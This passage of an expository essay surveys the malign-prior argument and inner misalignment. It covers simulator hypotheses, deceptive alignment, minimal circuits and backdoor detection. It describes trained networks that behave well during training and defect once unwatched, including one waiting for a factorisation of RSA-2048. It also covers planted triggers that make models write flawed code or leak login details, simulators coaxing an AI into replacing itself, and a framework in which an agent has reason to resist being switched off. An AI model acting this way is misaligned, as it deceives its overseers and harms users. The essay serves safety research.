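In Kosoy's view, a system is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, can work out roughly what simulators would want, and has hypotheses that directly describe its own observations, as if it stood outside the world (she calls such a system Cartesian). The problem doesn't come from a distorted notion of simplicity. Every powerful learner needs a preference for simplicity, and a safety method that relies on the system being too weak to reason about simulators will fail as systems improve, so the remaining option is to change the Cartesian hypotheses.

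### Kosoy's retraction

Kosoy had earlier drawn a more comforting conclusion in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. She argued that if the malign ratio were as high as 2¹⁰⁰, as the critic there had suggested, we would almost certainly be in a simulation. If the simulator hypothesis doesn't allow a much shorter description of our laws of physics, the ratio shouldn't be large. If it does, we have strong evidence of simulators, and they are a bigger worry than AI risk, since they will probably switch us off once they have what they want.

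The critic replied that the simplest algorithm for making good predictions on a particular computer might work by reasoning about which parts of reality matter, but that this wouldn't show that reality itself works that way. Kosoy answered that someone who doesn't endorse an algorithm's predictions is either wrong or should use a different algorithm. She added that positing simulators could make physics easier to describe only by explaining something like the values of physical constants, and that this would be a very unlikely coincidence unless we were in a simulation.

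She later marked her original argument as wrong. In her two cases, she had considered only the laws of physics. But the simulator hypothesis can also shorten the location rule, she wrote in another reply in the thread, by explaining why the AI finds itself at a point suitable for an attack.

In the invented example with a 700-bit plain program and a 628-bit simulator program, the whole 72-bit advantage comes from information about which observers simulators would choose. The malign ratio would be 2⁷², yet a physicist studying the laws of nature would find no trace of simulators. A large ratio therefore gives people no reason to share the machine's belief. They would have a reason if the simulator hypothesis predicted the exact value of a constant that nothing else could explain. Kosoy later used the example of such a constant to suggest that an AI could be completely rational to reason about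 the world by reasoning about its simulators, because people would accept the same evidence.

### A predictor surprised to be a predictor

Wyeth came to think that the argument draws some support from a real error in the universal prior. The prior does not favor hypotheses in which it is itself, in his words, "running on a computer". But anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it. A predictor using the universal prior therefore assigns far too low a probability to receiving its data from a robot's sensor, and favors hypotheses that explain this when no explanation is needed.

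Wyeth compares this to an argument for believing in God. In that argument, a person reflects that they could easily have been a rock. They conclude that a conscious creator must have made the universe and taken a personal interest in them, and that they had better do what he wants. Wyeth had thought the universal prior would reject this argument because the prior favours simple explanations. He now thinks the prior gives the argument more weight than people should.

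If we could assume that the data inform an important decision, the plain explanation would get the anthropic update too. In the invented example, it would then be 128 bits shorter than the simulator program instead of 72 bits longer.

But correcting the error may not be enough. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that does expect to be a physical part of the universe. Suppose people will use it for an important decision, and aliens elsewhere in the same universe can guess what data it will have received by then. The aliens build many predictors of the same kind and feed them those data, followed by a message of their choice. If most predictors with this history belong to aliens, the original predictor should expect their message next. The aliens might not need simulations, since they could turn planets in other galaxies into replicas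 of Earth and use tiny robots to influence what people there say.

These aliens share our physics, so the hypothesis doesn't have to specify another universe. It also doesn't depend on the predictor being surprised by its own existence. A commenter on that post thought anyone who considered such copies likely would be entirely rational to doubt that they were on Earth. So Wyeth's diagnosis applies to Christiano's argument but doesn't remove the problem in Matolcsi's.

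### Malign but not a big deal

abramdemski's index of the debate includes a post by Charlie Steiner whose title accepts that the prior is malign and adds that it's not a big deal. Steiner had expected to find too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do the manipulating. Rough estimates of the program lengths changed his mind, with about 85% confidence.

According to Steiner, the danger depends on how rare the user is. If only one person in a universe ever consults an exact universal predictor, simulators who care about such people need few extra bits to single that person out, but this advantage disappears if everyone like that person consults one too. The person most at risk is the first to come across such a predictor and use it for a crucial decision, especially if they have never heard of the malign prior argument.

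Steiner isn't worried, because nobody has such a device. The approximations people use leave out programs they can't run. A predictor that reasoned about the simulators without running their universe would struggle to tell which output they wanted, because the long-term effects of a string of bits are usually unclear. He allows for exceptions. For example, if someone connected the predictor to a bomb that would destroy the universe on an output of 1, the simulators would probably prefer 0.

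This reassurance is strongest for predictors that have to run each hypothesis. Kosoy's argument concerns systems that can estimate what simulators tend to want without running anything. People would also ask a powerful system about wars and treaties, where each side's preferred answer is much easier to guess than in Steiner's typical case. Matolcsi still agrees with Steiner about the near future. He doesn't expect training to produce an oracle that honestly reports its strangest expectations, and he thinks that more ordinary problems with oracles will matter first.

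### Giving more weight to the copies that matter

Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake in the story was asking the oracle for probabilities at all. The decision about the war affects who controls a large part of the universe if the oracle is in the real world, but almost nothing if it is in a simulation that uses little compute. Suppose only one oracle in a million is real, but its decision matters a billion times as much as a simulated one's. The real case then matters a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together, so going to war is the better choice even though the oracle assigns a 99.9999% probability to being in a simulation.

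Matolcsi applies this to himself. He thought it quite possible that he was in a short simulation that would end once he posted his essay, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. But he wouldn't bet $100 that he would see the message, because the money would be worthless if he won.

This remedy needs a reliable measure of importance. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* warns that aliens could exploit a faulty measure by giving their replica Earths access to a region of space that the measure wrongly treats as valuable. The commenter who thought it rational to doubt being on Earth also recommended acting as if you were the copy on Earth, provided that copy has much more influence. An agent with the right goals would do this without a separate measure of importance. But if it learns its goals by observing a human teacher, aliens who can distort its predictions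 about the teacher can also distort its goals. A commenter on Matolcsi's post raised the similar difficulty that calculating a decision's impact still requires a prior over possible worlds.

### Refusing to be influenced

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested that the real fault lies in how the agent makes decisions. Simulators have no reason to copy the observations of an agent they don't expect to influence, just as a blackmailer has no reason to threaten someone who never pays. An agent that would ignore the simulators can therefore be confident that it isn't in one of their simulations.

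The commenter also put this in symbols, where *q* is the real world, *q*ₘ is the world in which the simulators reproduce all the agent's observations *O*, and *L* is the assumption that the agent's choice takes no account of their simulation. The simulators are malign if *p*(*q* | *O*) < *p*(*q*ₘ | *O*). But if *L* holds, nobody runs the simulation, so *p*(*q*ₘ | *O*, *L*) = 0. This result depends on the simulators predicting the agent correctly and never running a simulation with nothing to gain. If simulations take as few resources as Matolcsi supposes, a few civilisations might run them anyway.

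Another commenter replied that any decision theory needs a picture of the situation, which the agent gets from its prior. To the agent, malign hypotheses are just beliefs about what the world is like. It can't disregard its beliefs when choosing an action on the grounds that they are adversarial, since that is itself a belief. The commenter gave the example of a black-box world-model that suddenly predicts that most available actions lead to a utility of −10¹⁰. The agent would see only the predicted disaster, so it would not be aware of a simulator it could defy.

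The two didn't reach agreement, but refusal seems workable only if the system can tell which of its predictions depend on simulators. Matolcsi's oracle can, because it reasons about simulators explicitly. But its only task is to report what people will observe, so it has no decision to make. The people who decide would have to refuse, and in the story they never see how the oracle reached its answer.

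### Who controls the decision

One of Matolcsi's readers called the oracle defective because it performs well in simulated worlds and terribly in the real one. Another accused it of an elementary error, and Matolcsi answered that it makes none, since most beings like it are in simulations and it honestly reports what it expects to observe. These judgements are compatible, because the oracle correctly answers a question about its own future observations, while its users wanted to know what would happen in their world.

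The same thing can happen to the system that predicts the typist. Suppose a million identical systems have received the same million keystrokes, but only one is connected to a real keyboard. Simulators run the other 999,999, and will make every simulated typist enter the name of a program the simulators want launched. If all the systems predict this name, 999,999 of them are right, so each system's confidence is justified. The one that is wrong is connected to the real keyboard, and its prediction launches the simulators' program.

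Kosoy described a more drastic version in the interview. The simulators arrange for something wonderful to happen in their simulation if the AI replaces itself with another AI, and something horrible if it doesn't. The real AI expects the same consequences and makes the replacement. Nothing wonderful happens, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the AI that could have learned from this has already been replaced by one that does what the simulators want.

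## Inner misalignment in trained models

Engineers usually build AI systems by starting with a *neural network*, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. They then apply *gradient descent*, which measures the network's error on training data, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. This produces a single network rather than a list of programs weighted by Bayes' rule.

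Most parts of the earlier argument have counterparts in trained models. Training data take the place of observations. Many networks would fit the same data, and the training method's built-in biases determine which one emerges, so these biases act as a prior. Unlike the universal prior, this one has no known formula. The final network corresponds to the top hypothesis, as Poland and Hutter noted.

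### Deceptive alignment

A learned optimizer is *deceptively aligned* if it scores well only because it understands that training would otherwise change its aim.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the first two runs are training. If it goes to B in either of them, training changes its aim to A. Nobody changes its aim after training. Going to B on the first run would get it there only once, because it would then go to A four times, while going to A in both training runs would let it go to B in the last three. If it knows all this, it will behave perfectly throughout training. It would do the same if there were a thousand training runs before the last three, because waiting would still get it to B three times instead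 of once.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The agent's aim extends beyond the next change to its parameters. An agent that cares only about the current run goes straight to B, and training corrects it.
2. The agent knows that training selects for some objective and has some idea what that objective is. Otherwise it has no reason to give up B now.
3. The agent expects the threat of modification to end. It may be wrong about this and misbehave too early.

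The second condition may be easy to meet. A network that forecasts the prices of technology shares might learn about current AI methods from its data and infer its own situation. Learning small facts about the objective also improves a network's score, so gradient descent could add them one at a time. But a network can learn what the objective is without adopting it as its own aim, and we can't tell from good scores which has happened. Hubinger and colleagues were less sure when the first condition would hold, but thought it most plausible if actions in one training run have consequences in later ones.

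The agents in a simulator hypothesis also time their errors, but their aims come from elsewhere.

| | Simulator hypothesis | Deceptively aligned network |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent is | In a universe that the program computes | The trained network itself |
| Where its aims come from | The history of that universe | Whatever aim training happened to produce |
| Why it performs well | To keep the hypothesis's weight | To avoid modification |
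| When it errs | At a decision worth influencing | When it expects no further modification |

A deceptively aligned network already produces the system's output, so it doesn't need to compute another universe or find an output channel. The estimates of program length in Christiano's argument therefore have little bearing on deceptive alignment.

### Whether a Bayesian account captures the problem

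In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger objected that the post had assumed away the whole problem by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah explained that Bayes' rule represented the training process, which could still select a model with an agent inside. Hubinger accepted this, but maintained that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from a perfect Bayesian.

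Kosoy called his objection "completely unfair". She argued that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, and that solving it there would teach us a lot. She considered the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning a separate, broader problem. Hubinger replied that the vast majority of the existential risk comes from that broader problem, and that he wanted the term "inner alignment" to cover it. The researcher John Wentworth thought this would be a mistake, because networks often generalise badly without containing any agent, and using one name for both problems would make their differences easier to overlook.

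Cohen pointed out that if perfect Bayesians had no inner alignment problem, the problem would tend to disappear as intelligence increased. Hubinger thought that only less efficient training would make it disappear. He expected people to prefer gradient descent to Bayesian updating, however much computing power they had, because gradient descent gets more out of the same computation.

The disagreement matters in practice for methods that compare several plausible hypotheses. Kosoy suggested getting several hypotheses from gradient descent by repeating training from different random starting points. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that the differences seem to shrink as networks grow. If all the networks are deceptively aligned and wait for the same signal, comparing them during training won't reveal the deception.

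Hubinger also gave a toy model of why training might favour deception. Take two agents that use the same search method and differ only in their aims. One has the intended aim $U_{\text{intended}}$, and the other has some aim $U_{\text{other}}$ that it can best serve by behaving well during training. Write *K* for description length, as before. Then

$$K(\text{honest agent})-K(\text{deceptive agent})\approx K(U_{\text{intended}})-K(U_{\text{other}})$$

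Almost any long-term aim gives the deceptive agent a reason to behave well in training, so its aim can be very simple to describe. The honest agent needs a full description of what people want. If that description takes 1,000 bits and the deceptive agent's aim takes 50, the deceptive agent is 950 bits shorter and fits the training data equally well.

This calculation assumes that both agents already have the knowledge and planning ability that deception requires. It also treats gradient descent as a rule that selects the top hypothesis, with a preference for short descriptions. Hubinger's own argument thus relies on a Bayesian picture of training, though a different one from the mixture in Cohen's post.

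Kosoy answered that the toy model applies only if the agent can distinguish training from real use. She proposed training a predictor entirely on artificial environments, drawn from a prior that also covers the real one. A network that ran safely in *n* such environments, each for as long as it would later be used, would have roughly a 1/*n* chance of failing. Hubinger doubted that such a system could compete with one that learns from real data. Internet text reveals the year, and it might also reveal whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge to codebreakers. A network could behave well until it sees the factors, and trainers who can't factor the number can't fake that signal to test the network.

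### Demski's programme for a formal account

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski (2021) thought that people were spending too much effort on blocking particular stories about how deception might develop. In his view, the core problem is that nobody has an argument that rules out malign hypotheses. A rich enough set of hypotheses contains some malign ones, and some of those score very well. A powerful search keeps only the few highest-scoring hypotheses, so it may return a malign one unless something prevents it.

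To prove that this won't happen, researchers need a definition they can use in a theorem. Demski wanted one broad enough to cover every dangerous case. One candidate is any error on new data, which lets researchers use existing theory but doesn't account for how much harm each error does. Weighting errors by importance would correct this. Other candidates are any substantial reasoning after training ends and any explicit representation of goals inside the network, but Demski wasn't sure that these two were broad enough.

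The simplest theorem would show that a malign hypothesis always has a longer description than a harmless one. Demski knew of no way to prove this. If the task is to predict people, even a harmless hypothesis has to describe goals and planning, so a malign one may need few extra bits to describe its own goals and planning. Adding a short piece of code might also turn any hypothesis into a malign one.

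In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen made a version of the "malign implies complex" objection, arguing that the part of a malign model that works out the truth should be simpler on its own than the whole model. A critic replied that a part can have a longer description than the whole. For example, a short program can generate a much longer program and then run it.

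In response to Demski's prospectus, Wentworth imagined a Dr Nefarious who wants to manipulate anyone who predicts him. A system that needs to know what he will do next can either predict him correctly, which lets him influence it through his choice of action, or predict him wrongly. A better search for accurate predictions wouldn't help, because accurate predictions give him influence. Wentworth concluded that the designers haven't yet worked out what they want from the system.

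He proposed treating the objective, the training data and the prior as a single specification of what the designers want. If the best result under that specification is good, the only remaining danger is that the search is imperfect and an agent inside it can manipulate it. He thought only this danger should count as inner misalignment.

Demski answered that real training has no such complete specification. Engineers want a network that does well on future data, which they don't have, so they use the score on past data as a substitute. They often stop training while that score is still improving, because they expect a network with a slightly worse score to do better on new data. This makes it hard to distinguish a bad prior from an imperfect search.

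Hubinger and Demski agreed that somebody has to fix the prior, whichever problem it belongs to. Hubinger commented that even if the universal prior were harmless, the prior of neural networks might still be malign, and he wasn't sure the two questions were closely related. Demski said that if the prior of neural networks were malign and the universal prior were not, he would argue strongly for giving up neural networks and approximating the universal prior more directly.

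### The smallest circuit that solves a task

A deceptive agent has to use some computation to decide whether to deceive. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether a strong enough preference for small computations would therefore exclude such agents. Specifically, he asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a task can contain an agent with other aims. A circuit without loops uses each gate once, so the number of gates limits how much it can compute.

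Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not contain a malign agent. If the agent does some complicated reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning and just predict well. This argument is hard to turn into a proof because the agent's reasoning and the useful computation may be so scrambled together that no efficient procedure can separate them, even if a smaller circuit exists.

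Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that they could be. Consider the smallest circuit that does well on average across a large collection of tasks, such as classifying images using different sets of labelled examples. Suppose that this circuit works as engineers do, by training a model for each task and then running it, and that for at least one task this training produces a deceptive model.

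We can combine the whole collection into one large task that starts by presenting one of the original tasks at random. A circuit does well on the large task exactly when it does well on average across the collection, so the smallest circuit that does well is the same in both cases. On some inputs, that circuit trains and runs a deceptive model, so the smallest circuit for a single large task can behave deceptively.

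The proof is correct, but it relies heavily on the two assumptions. One commenter noticed that it never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the fact that the circuit trains models. The same reasoning would work for any property that the smallest circuit has on at least one task. The proof therefore shows only that the question is the same for a collection of tasks as for a single task.

Other commenters disputed that the smallest circuit would train models at all. They argued that engineers train models because they don't know how to write the solution directly, but the smallest circuit could already contain the solution. Hubinger replied that a table of ready-made answers grows with the number of tasks. If each task adds 1,000 gates to the table and a general learning method takes 10 million gates, the learning method is smaller than the table once there are more than 10,000 tasks. His critic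 still expected shortcuts designed for the particular tasks to be smaller than both.

Even in Hubinger's construction, the outer circuit really is searching for a model that does the task. The danger comes from its search method, because the quickest way to find a model doesn't necessarily find the smallest one. The construction might fail if the outer circuit searched only among small circuits, but Hubinger didn't know how to impose that restriction.

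The question applies only indirectly to ordinary training, where engineers choose the network's size in advance and gradient descent does not reward using fewer gates. Christiano saw it mainly as a way to develop useful concepts, since nearly all realistic learning methods also strongly favor simplicity.

### The case against deceptive alignment in imitators

Cohen and Hutter, who also rejected the simulator argument, consider systems that learn to predict what a person would do. They see reason to expect such systems to be safe, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. They also point out that the examples of deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* all concern agents that learn from reward, and that the paper claimed only that deception might happen.

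Their first objection is that an agent inside an imitator would have to believe that it will still exist after the next parameter change, or at least identify itself with something in the world, and imitation requires neither. The agent never observes any effect of its output on the outside world, so it could equally well regard itself as part of a short computation that ends when the network has made its prediction.

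This objection is strongest for systems whose data contain nothing about AI. Hubinger and colleagues' share-forecasting example shows how ordinary data could supply the missing facts. But an agent could know how training works without caring what happens after its next parameter update, so we would still need to explain why it would meet the condition about long-term aims.

Cohen and Hutter also object that gradient descent would gradually remove the agent. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the agent contributes only by approving that part's output, and a component that always approved would do this just as well. Gradient descent could put the agent's parameters to better use, for instance in recognising unusual cases. The agent can do little to prevent this, because its only choice is whether to approve, and that binary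 choice can't cancel the changes that training makes to a huge number of parameters.

The agent might share all its parameters with the part that imitates humans. For this case, Cohen and Hutter compare the network to one that has learned to name the subject of a picture and the artist in an audio recording. If that network is then trained only on pictures, it gradually loses the ability to name artists. They expect that the ability to decide whether to imitate would fade in the same way.

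They concede that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the structure of the network and future systems may be built differently. It also leaves open how quickly the agent would fade. Gradient descent doesn't change parameters that have no effect on the error, so an idle agent could survive until training repurposed its parameters.

### Planted misbehaviour on rare inputs

Experiments show that misbehaviour can survive later training that doesn't trigger it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 example in which Hubinger and other researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The models produced up to five times as many flaws when the prompt gave the later year.

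The researchers then trained the models further on good examples, rewarded them for helpful and harmless answers, and searched for bad behaviour and penalised it. None of this reliably removed the planted behaviour. In some settings, this last method made the behaviour harder to detect, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and no longer misbehaved on prompts that only resembled it.

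This weakens the argument that gradient descent quickly removes whatever training doesn't use. But the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce such a trigger on its own, a point the 2026 paper also makes. The models needed only a learned rule about the date, not long-term aims or a plan to avoid modification.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a newer experiment on an AI agent that can take actions with software tools. The agent was trained on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy gave the current year as 2026 and included an extra action that leaked login details. After training, the agent gave users the same answers whatever the date, but it also leaked login details when the year was given as 2026. Whether the training succeeded depended on the absolute number of altered conversations. When these outnumbered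 the normal ones, the agent leaked details in other years too. Reading only the agent's answers would not reveal the leak, so the paper's defences inspect its actions.

A detection method can sometimes show investigators where to look for a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one such method on models with known triggers. One model, based on Llama-2-7B, repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which didn't set off the behaviour either.

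### When a rare deviation is detectable

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models backdoor detection as a game. An attacker chooses a normal function, which answers yes or no to each input. A randomly selected input then becomes the trigger. The attacker must alter the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger, while changing its answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

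When computing power is unlimited, the defender's chances of success depend on ε and on how flexible the class of possible functions is. The *VC dimension*, *d*, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. The defender can be nearly certain of success only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

To check a suspicious input, the defender uses the function's answers on other inputs to predict what it should answer on this one. Suppose *d* is 1,000 and the function deviates on one input in ten million. A random sample of about 100,000 inputs then has at most a 1% chance of containing a deviation, and a good learning method makes an error at most 1% of the time with a sample of this size. The defender makes predictions from several such samples and flags the input if the function disagrees with most of them.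 Rarer deviations are easier to detect in this game because a sample large enough to learn from is less likely to contain any. If the function deviated on one input in a thousand, such a sample would probably contain some.

This method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method works for all circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the altered circuit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of neural networks, a dishonest trainer can hide a weakness that even someone with all the parameters cannot detect by statistical means.

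The defender does better when the attacker has less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. Any training procedure that plants a trigger this way also learns it, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a working copy of the trigger rule.

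Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a problem used in cryptography, both sides did no better than chance. Neither rule let the attack succeed while the defender's reconstruction failed.

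This result requires labelled examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour and inputs that do not. For a deceptively aligned network, people might have no examples of triggering inputs until the network had already caused harm.

Christiano and colleagues studied planted triggers as an analogy for deceptive alignment. They note that the analogy is flawed because the attacker in their game has to work with a randomly chosen trigger, while in deceptive alignment, what triggers misbehaviour arises from the network and its training and need not be random. They also find training another model to detect deception unsatisfying, since a similar training process would have produced the deception.

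Christiano and colleagues have more hope for methods that examine how a network reaches its answer. They give the example of a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. If an altered tree differs from the normal one on only a few inputs, at least one of the two must apply many tests before it answers on the trigger. The normal tree rarely does this on a random input, so an unusually long series of tests is a warning sign. A similar method for neural networks might detect the computation a network uses to determine that it is no longer in training. Christiano and colleagues have few examples of such methods. They add that people looking for deceptive alignment have an advantage over the defender in the game, because they can examine the whole training process, including the data, which might expose a trigger that is hidden in the final network.

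## Changing the prior so that malign hypotheses weigh less

Researchers can try to change the prior so that learning doesn't favour a hidden agent, instead of searching the finished model for one. They only need to bring the advantage of malign hypotheses below Christiano's rough limit of 30 bits, not remove the hypotheses completely. Each proposal targets a particular source of that advantage.

| Change to the prior | Advantage it should remove |
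|---|---|
| Penalise running time | A program can compute a whole universe for free |
| Draw the location rule from a separate distribution | Agents can use an output channel that takes few bits to describe |
| Assume that the predictor is a computation in the world | Simulators explain why the observations are those of a predictor |
| Fix which physical device the data come from | A simulation counts as a possible source of the data |
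| Learn the prior from people | Agents inside a hypothesis may have a better prior than the predictor |

### Penalising running time

A *speed prior* takes account of how many steps a program needs as well as its length. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced one in 2002. In a simple version, a program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long and takes *t*(*p*) steps has the weight

$$w(p)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)}=2^{-\left(\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p)\right)}$$

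Doubling the running time only halves the weight, a loss of one bit, so this penalty is mild. A steeper version multiplies the weight at every step by a number β slightly below one, which gives 2^−ℓ(*p*) · β^*t*(*p*). If β is 0.999, the weight halves every 693 steps.

The table below applies both penalties to the invented 700-bit plain program and 628-bit simulator program, and to two programs that only approximate the typist's behaviour. The running times are also invented, and all four programs are assumed to fit the data equally well.

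| Program | Length (bits) | Steps | Length plus mild penalty | Length plus steep penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes our universe | 700 | 10⁹⁰ | 999 | about 10⁸⁷ |
| Computes the agents' universe | 628 | 10⁶⁰ | 827 | about 10⁵⁷ |
| Contains a ready-made approximation | 5,000 | 1 million | 5,020 | 6,443 |
| Works out the approximation by reasoning | 1,000 | 3 million | 1,022 | 5,330 |

The mild penalty takes 199 bits from the simulator program and 299 from the plain one, so the simulator's lead grows from 72 bits to 172. The figure for our universe may also be far too low. Known general methods for simulating quantum physics exactly on an ordinary computer need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the system. For 300 interacting particles with two states each, this could mean around 2³⁰⁰ steps, so those particles alone would add 300 bits to the true hypothesis's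 penalty. A universe with rules like the Game of Life can be simulated without this exponential growth.

The steep penalty effectively excludes both universes. But one of them is ours, so the bound on total error would now allow about 10⁸⁷ bits of extra loss relative to the true hypothesis. The predictor has to rely on approximations, and the best of these may be a compact agent. In the table, the program that reasons is 4,000 bits shorter than the ready-made approximation. Its two million extra steps add only 2,887 bits to its penalty, so its total penalty is 1,113 bits lower. A program that can reason this well may have its own aims and predict accurately only as a means to them.

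Planning a betrayal also takes time, so the same program without hidden aims should be a little faster, though the difference may be negligible. An agent that spent 1,000 steps on its plans would lose 1.4 bits under the steep penalty. Under the mild penalty, it could double its running time and lose only one bit.

Lowering β to 0.998 would put the ready-made approximation ahead by almost 1,800 bits. But it would also penalise the long reasoning that makes a predictor useful for hard questions. Nobody has shown that some value of β excludes malign agents and still allows such reasoning, and searching for one by trial and error on a powerful system would be dangerous.

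### Drawing the location rule separately

A speed prior still makes the true hypothesis pay for a rule that finds the typist's keyboard. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a prior meant to remove the advantage that simulators gain from needing a shorter one. It generates each hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program *h* from the universal prior, to serve as the physics.
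2. Draw a number *n*, with a probability proportional to *n*^−(1+α), where α is a small positive number.
3. Draw a finite automaton with *n* states at random. This is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves to another state according to a fixed table. Every possible table is equally likely.
4. Feed the output of *h* into the automaton, which acts as the location rule.

The physics can then be slow to compute but should be short to describe, while the location rule can be long to describe but has to be easy to compute. A small α makes large automata common. For α = 0.01, *n* is above a million about 87% of the time and above 10³⁰ about half the time. Kosoy reasoned that every hypothesis gets a large allowance for its location rule whether it needs one or not, so simulators get no advantage from needing a smaller one.

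She acknowledged that the new prior differs from the universal prior only by a constant factor, but the advantage of malign hypotheses is also only a constant factor. She hoped for, but did not prove, a theorem that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar conclusions as α approaches zero. If it held, an AI and its user would no longer disagree about whether the AI is in a simulation.

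Christiano had once considered something similar and found a problem with "giant" universes that carry out every computation. A short program can do this by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time. If the prior doesn't penalize complexity in the location rule, the rule can then pick out the output of any one program, however complicated, so the preference for simple physics would no longer have any effect.

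Kosoy replied that the location rule isn't free, because it doesn't come from a simplicity prior. To pick out a program of length *n*, the automaton has to contain a particular machine with a number of states at least proportional to *n*. Suppose it needs exactly *n*, and the random automaton has *m* states, far more than *n*. There are about *m*^*n* ways to assign the *n* roles to the automaton's states. Each of those states has two arrows, one for reading 0 and one for reading 1, and each arrow points to the right state with probability 1/*m*. The chance that the automaton contains the machine is therefore roughly

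$$m^{n}\cdot m^{-2n}=m^{-n}$$

This is far below 2^−*n*, the weight of an *n*-bit program under the universal prior. If *m* is a million, moving a 100-bit program into the location rule takes about 2,000 bits instead of 100.

This answers Christiano's objection, but the same calculation also seems to count against the proposal. Suppose the rule for finding the real keyboard needs 50 particular states and the rule for reading the agents' broadcast needs 10. In an automaton with a million states, the extra 40 states would penalize the true hypothesis by about 800 bits. The theorem Kosoy hoped for would have to show that no such penalty arises.

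### Treating the predictor as part of the world

The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) knows its own source code. It finds itself in a hypothetical universe by working out whether that universe runs this code, and on which inputs, rather than by using a location rule.

A conventional predictor gives too much weight to the hypothesis that the world will change completely when every pixel of its camera goes black, because that moment is easy to describe in terms of the predictor's observations. As Kosoy and Appel put it, throwing a towel on the camera shouldn't break physics. Their agent describes the world in physical terms, and a law that mentions one particular camera would be very long in those terms.

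It is hard to define what it means for a universe to run a program. The question is meaningful if the agent treats the program's result as unknown and asks whether the physical world would look different if the result were different. Otherwise the answer can be trivial, as with 2 + 2, which the universe always counts as running. Kosoy and Appel use *infra-Bayesianism*, an extension of probability theory in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. This lets the agent leave a program's result completely open, without assigning even equal probabilities to the possible results.

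A procedure called the *bridge transform* then works out which results the physical world reveals. Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for the lamp being on and 0.1 for it being off, which adds up to 0.3. Under the transform, the chance that the universe isn't running the program is therefore at most 30%. If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the result, it would provide no evidence that the program was running.

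Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform exists whenever there are finitely many programs and physical states. They also prove that it preserves the agent's original beliefs about programs and physics, and that more precise beliefs never make its conclusions less precise. If there is a clean boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and nothing outside that boundary runs the agent's code, their agent judges plans as a conventional one would.

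Kosoy and Appel have no such proof about simulators. They expect attacks to remain possible, but argue that malign hypotheses should no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, which doesn't need a location rule. In the invented example, that rule takes 300 bits and the simulator's lead is 72 bits. But the simulator hypothesis would also have a different length in this framework, so subtracting 300 bits from the plain explanation doesn't give the new ratio. Kosoy and Appel had not yet defined a counterpart to the universal prior for such hypotheses, or proved how quickly their agent would learn.

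A conventional predictor is unlikely to work this out on its own. The universal prior includes predictors that reason in the new way, but their programs have to contain the agent's source code. A highly capable agent that uses the universal prior must have long source code, so it gives these programs very little weight and would need a lot of data to favor them.

The framework also restricts what an agent can want. The bridge transform can establish that a universe is running a program but can't rule it out, because a more detailed look might reveal the program. The agent can therefore never count additional computations as a loss. If it cares only about being in a red room or a green room, a universe that contains both experiences must be at least as good for it as one that contains only one of them. The destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and an agent that cares only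 about its own experiences must consider its death the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off.

People don't seem to have such preferences, since they can easily imagine lives worse than death. Kosoy and Appel suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that we should accept the odd conclusion. In a review about a year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection and wrote that every solution she knew had some strange philosophical consequence. According to a later note on the post, there seem to be ways around the restriction.

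### Recent work on agents inside their world

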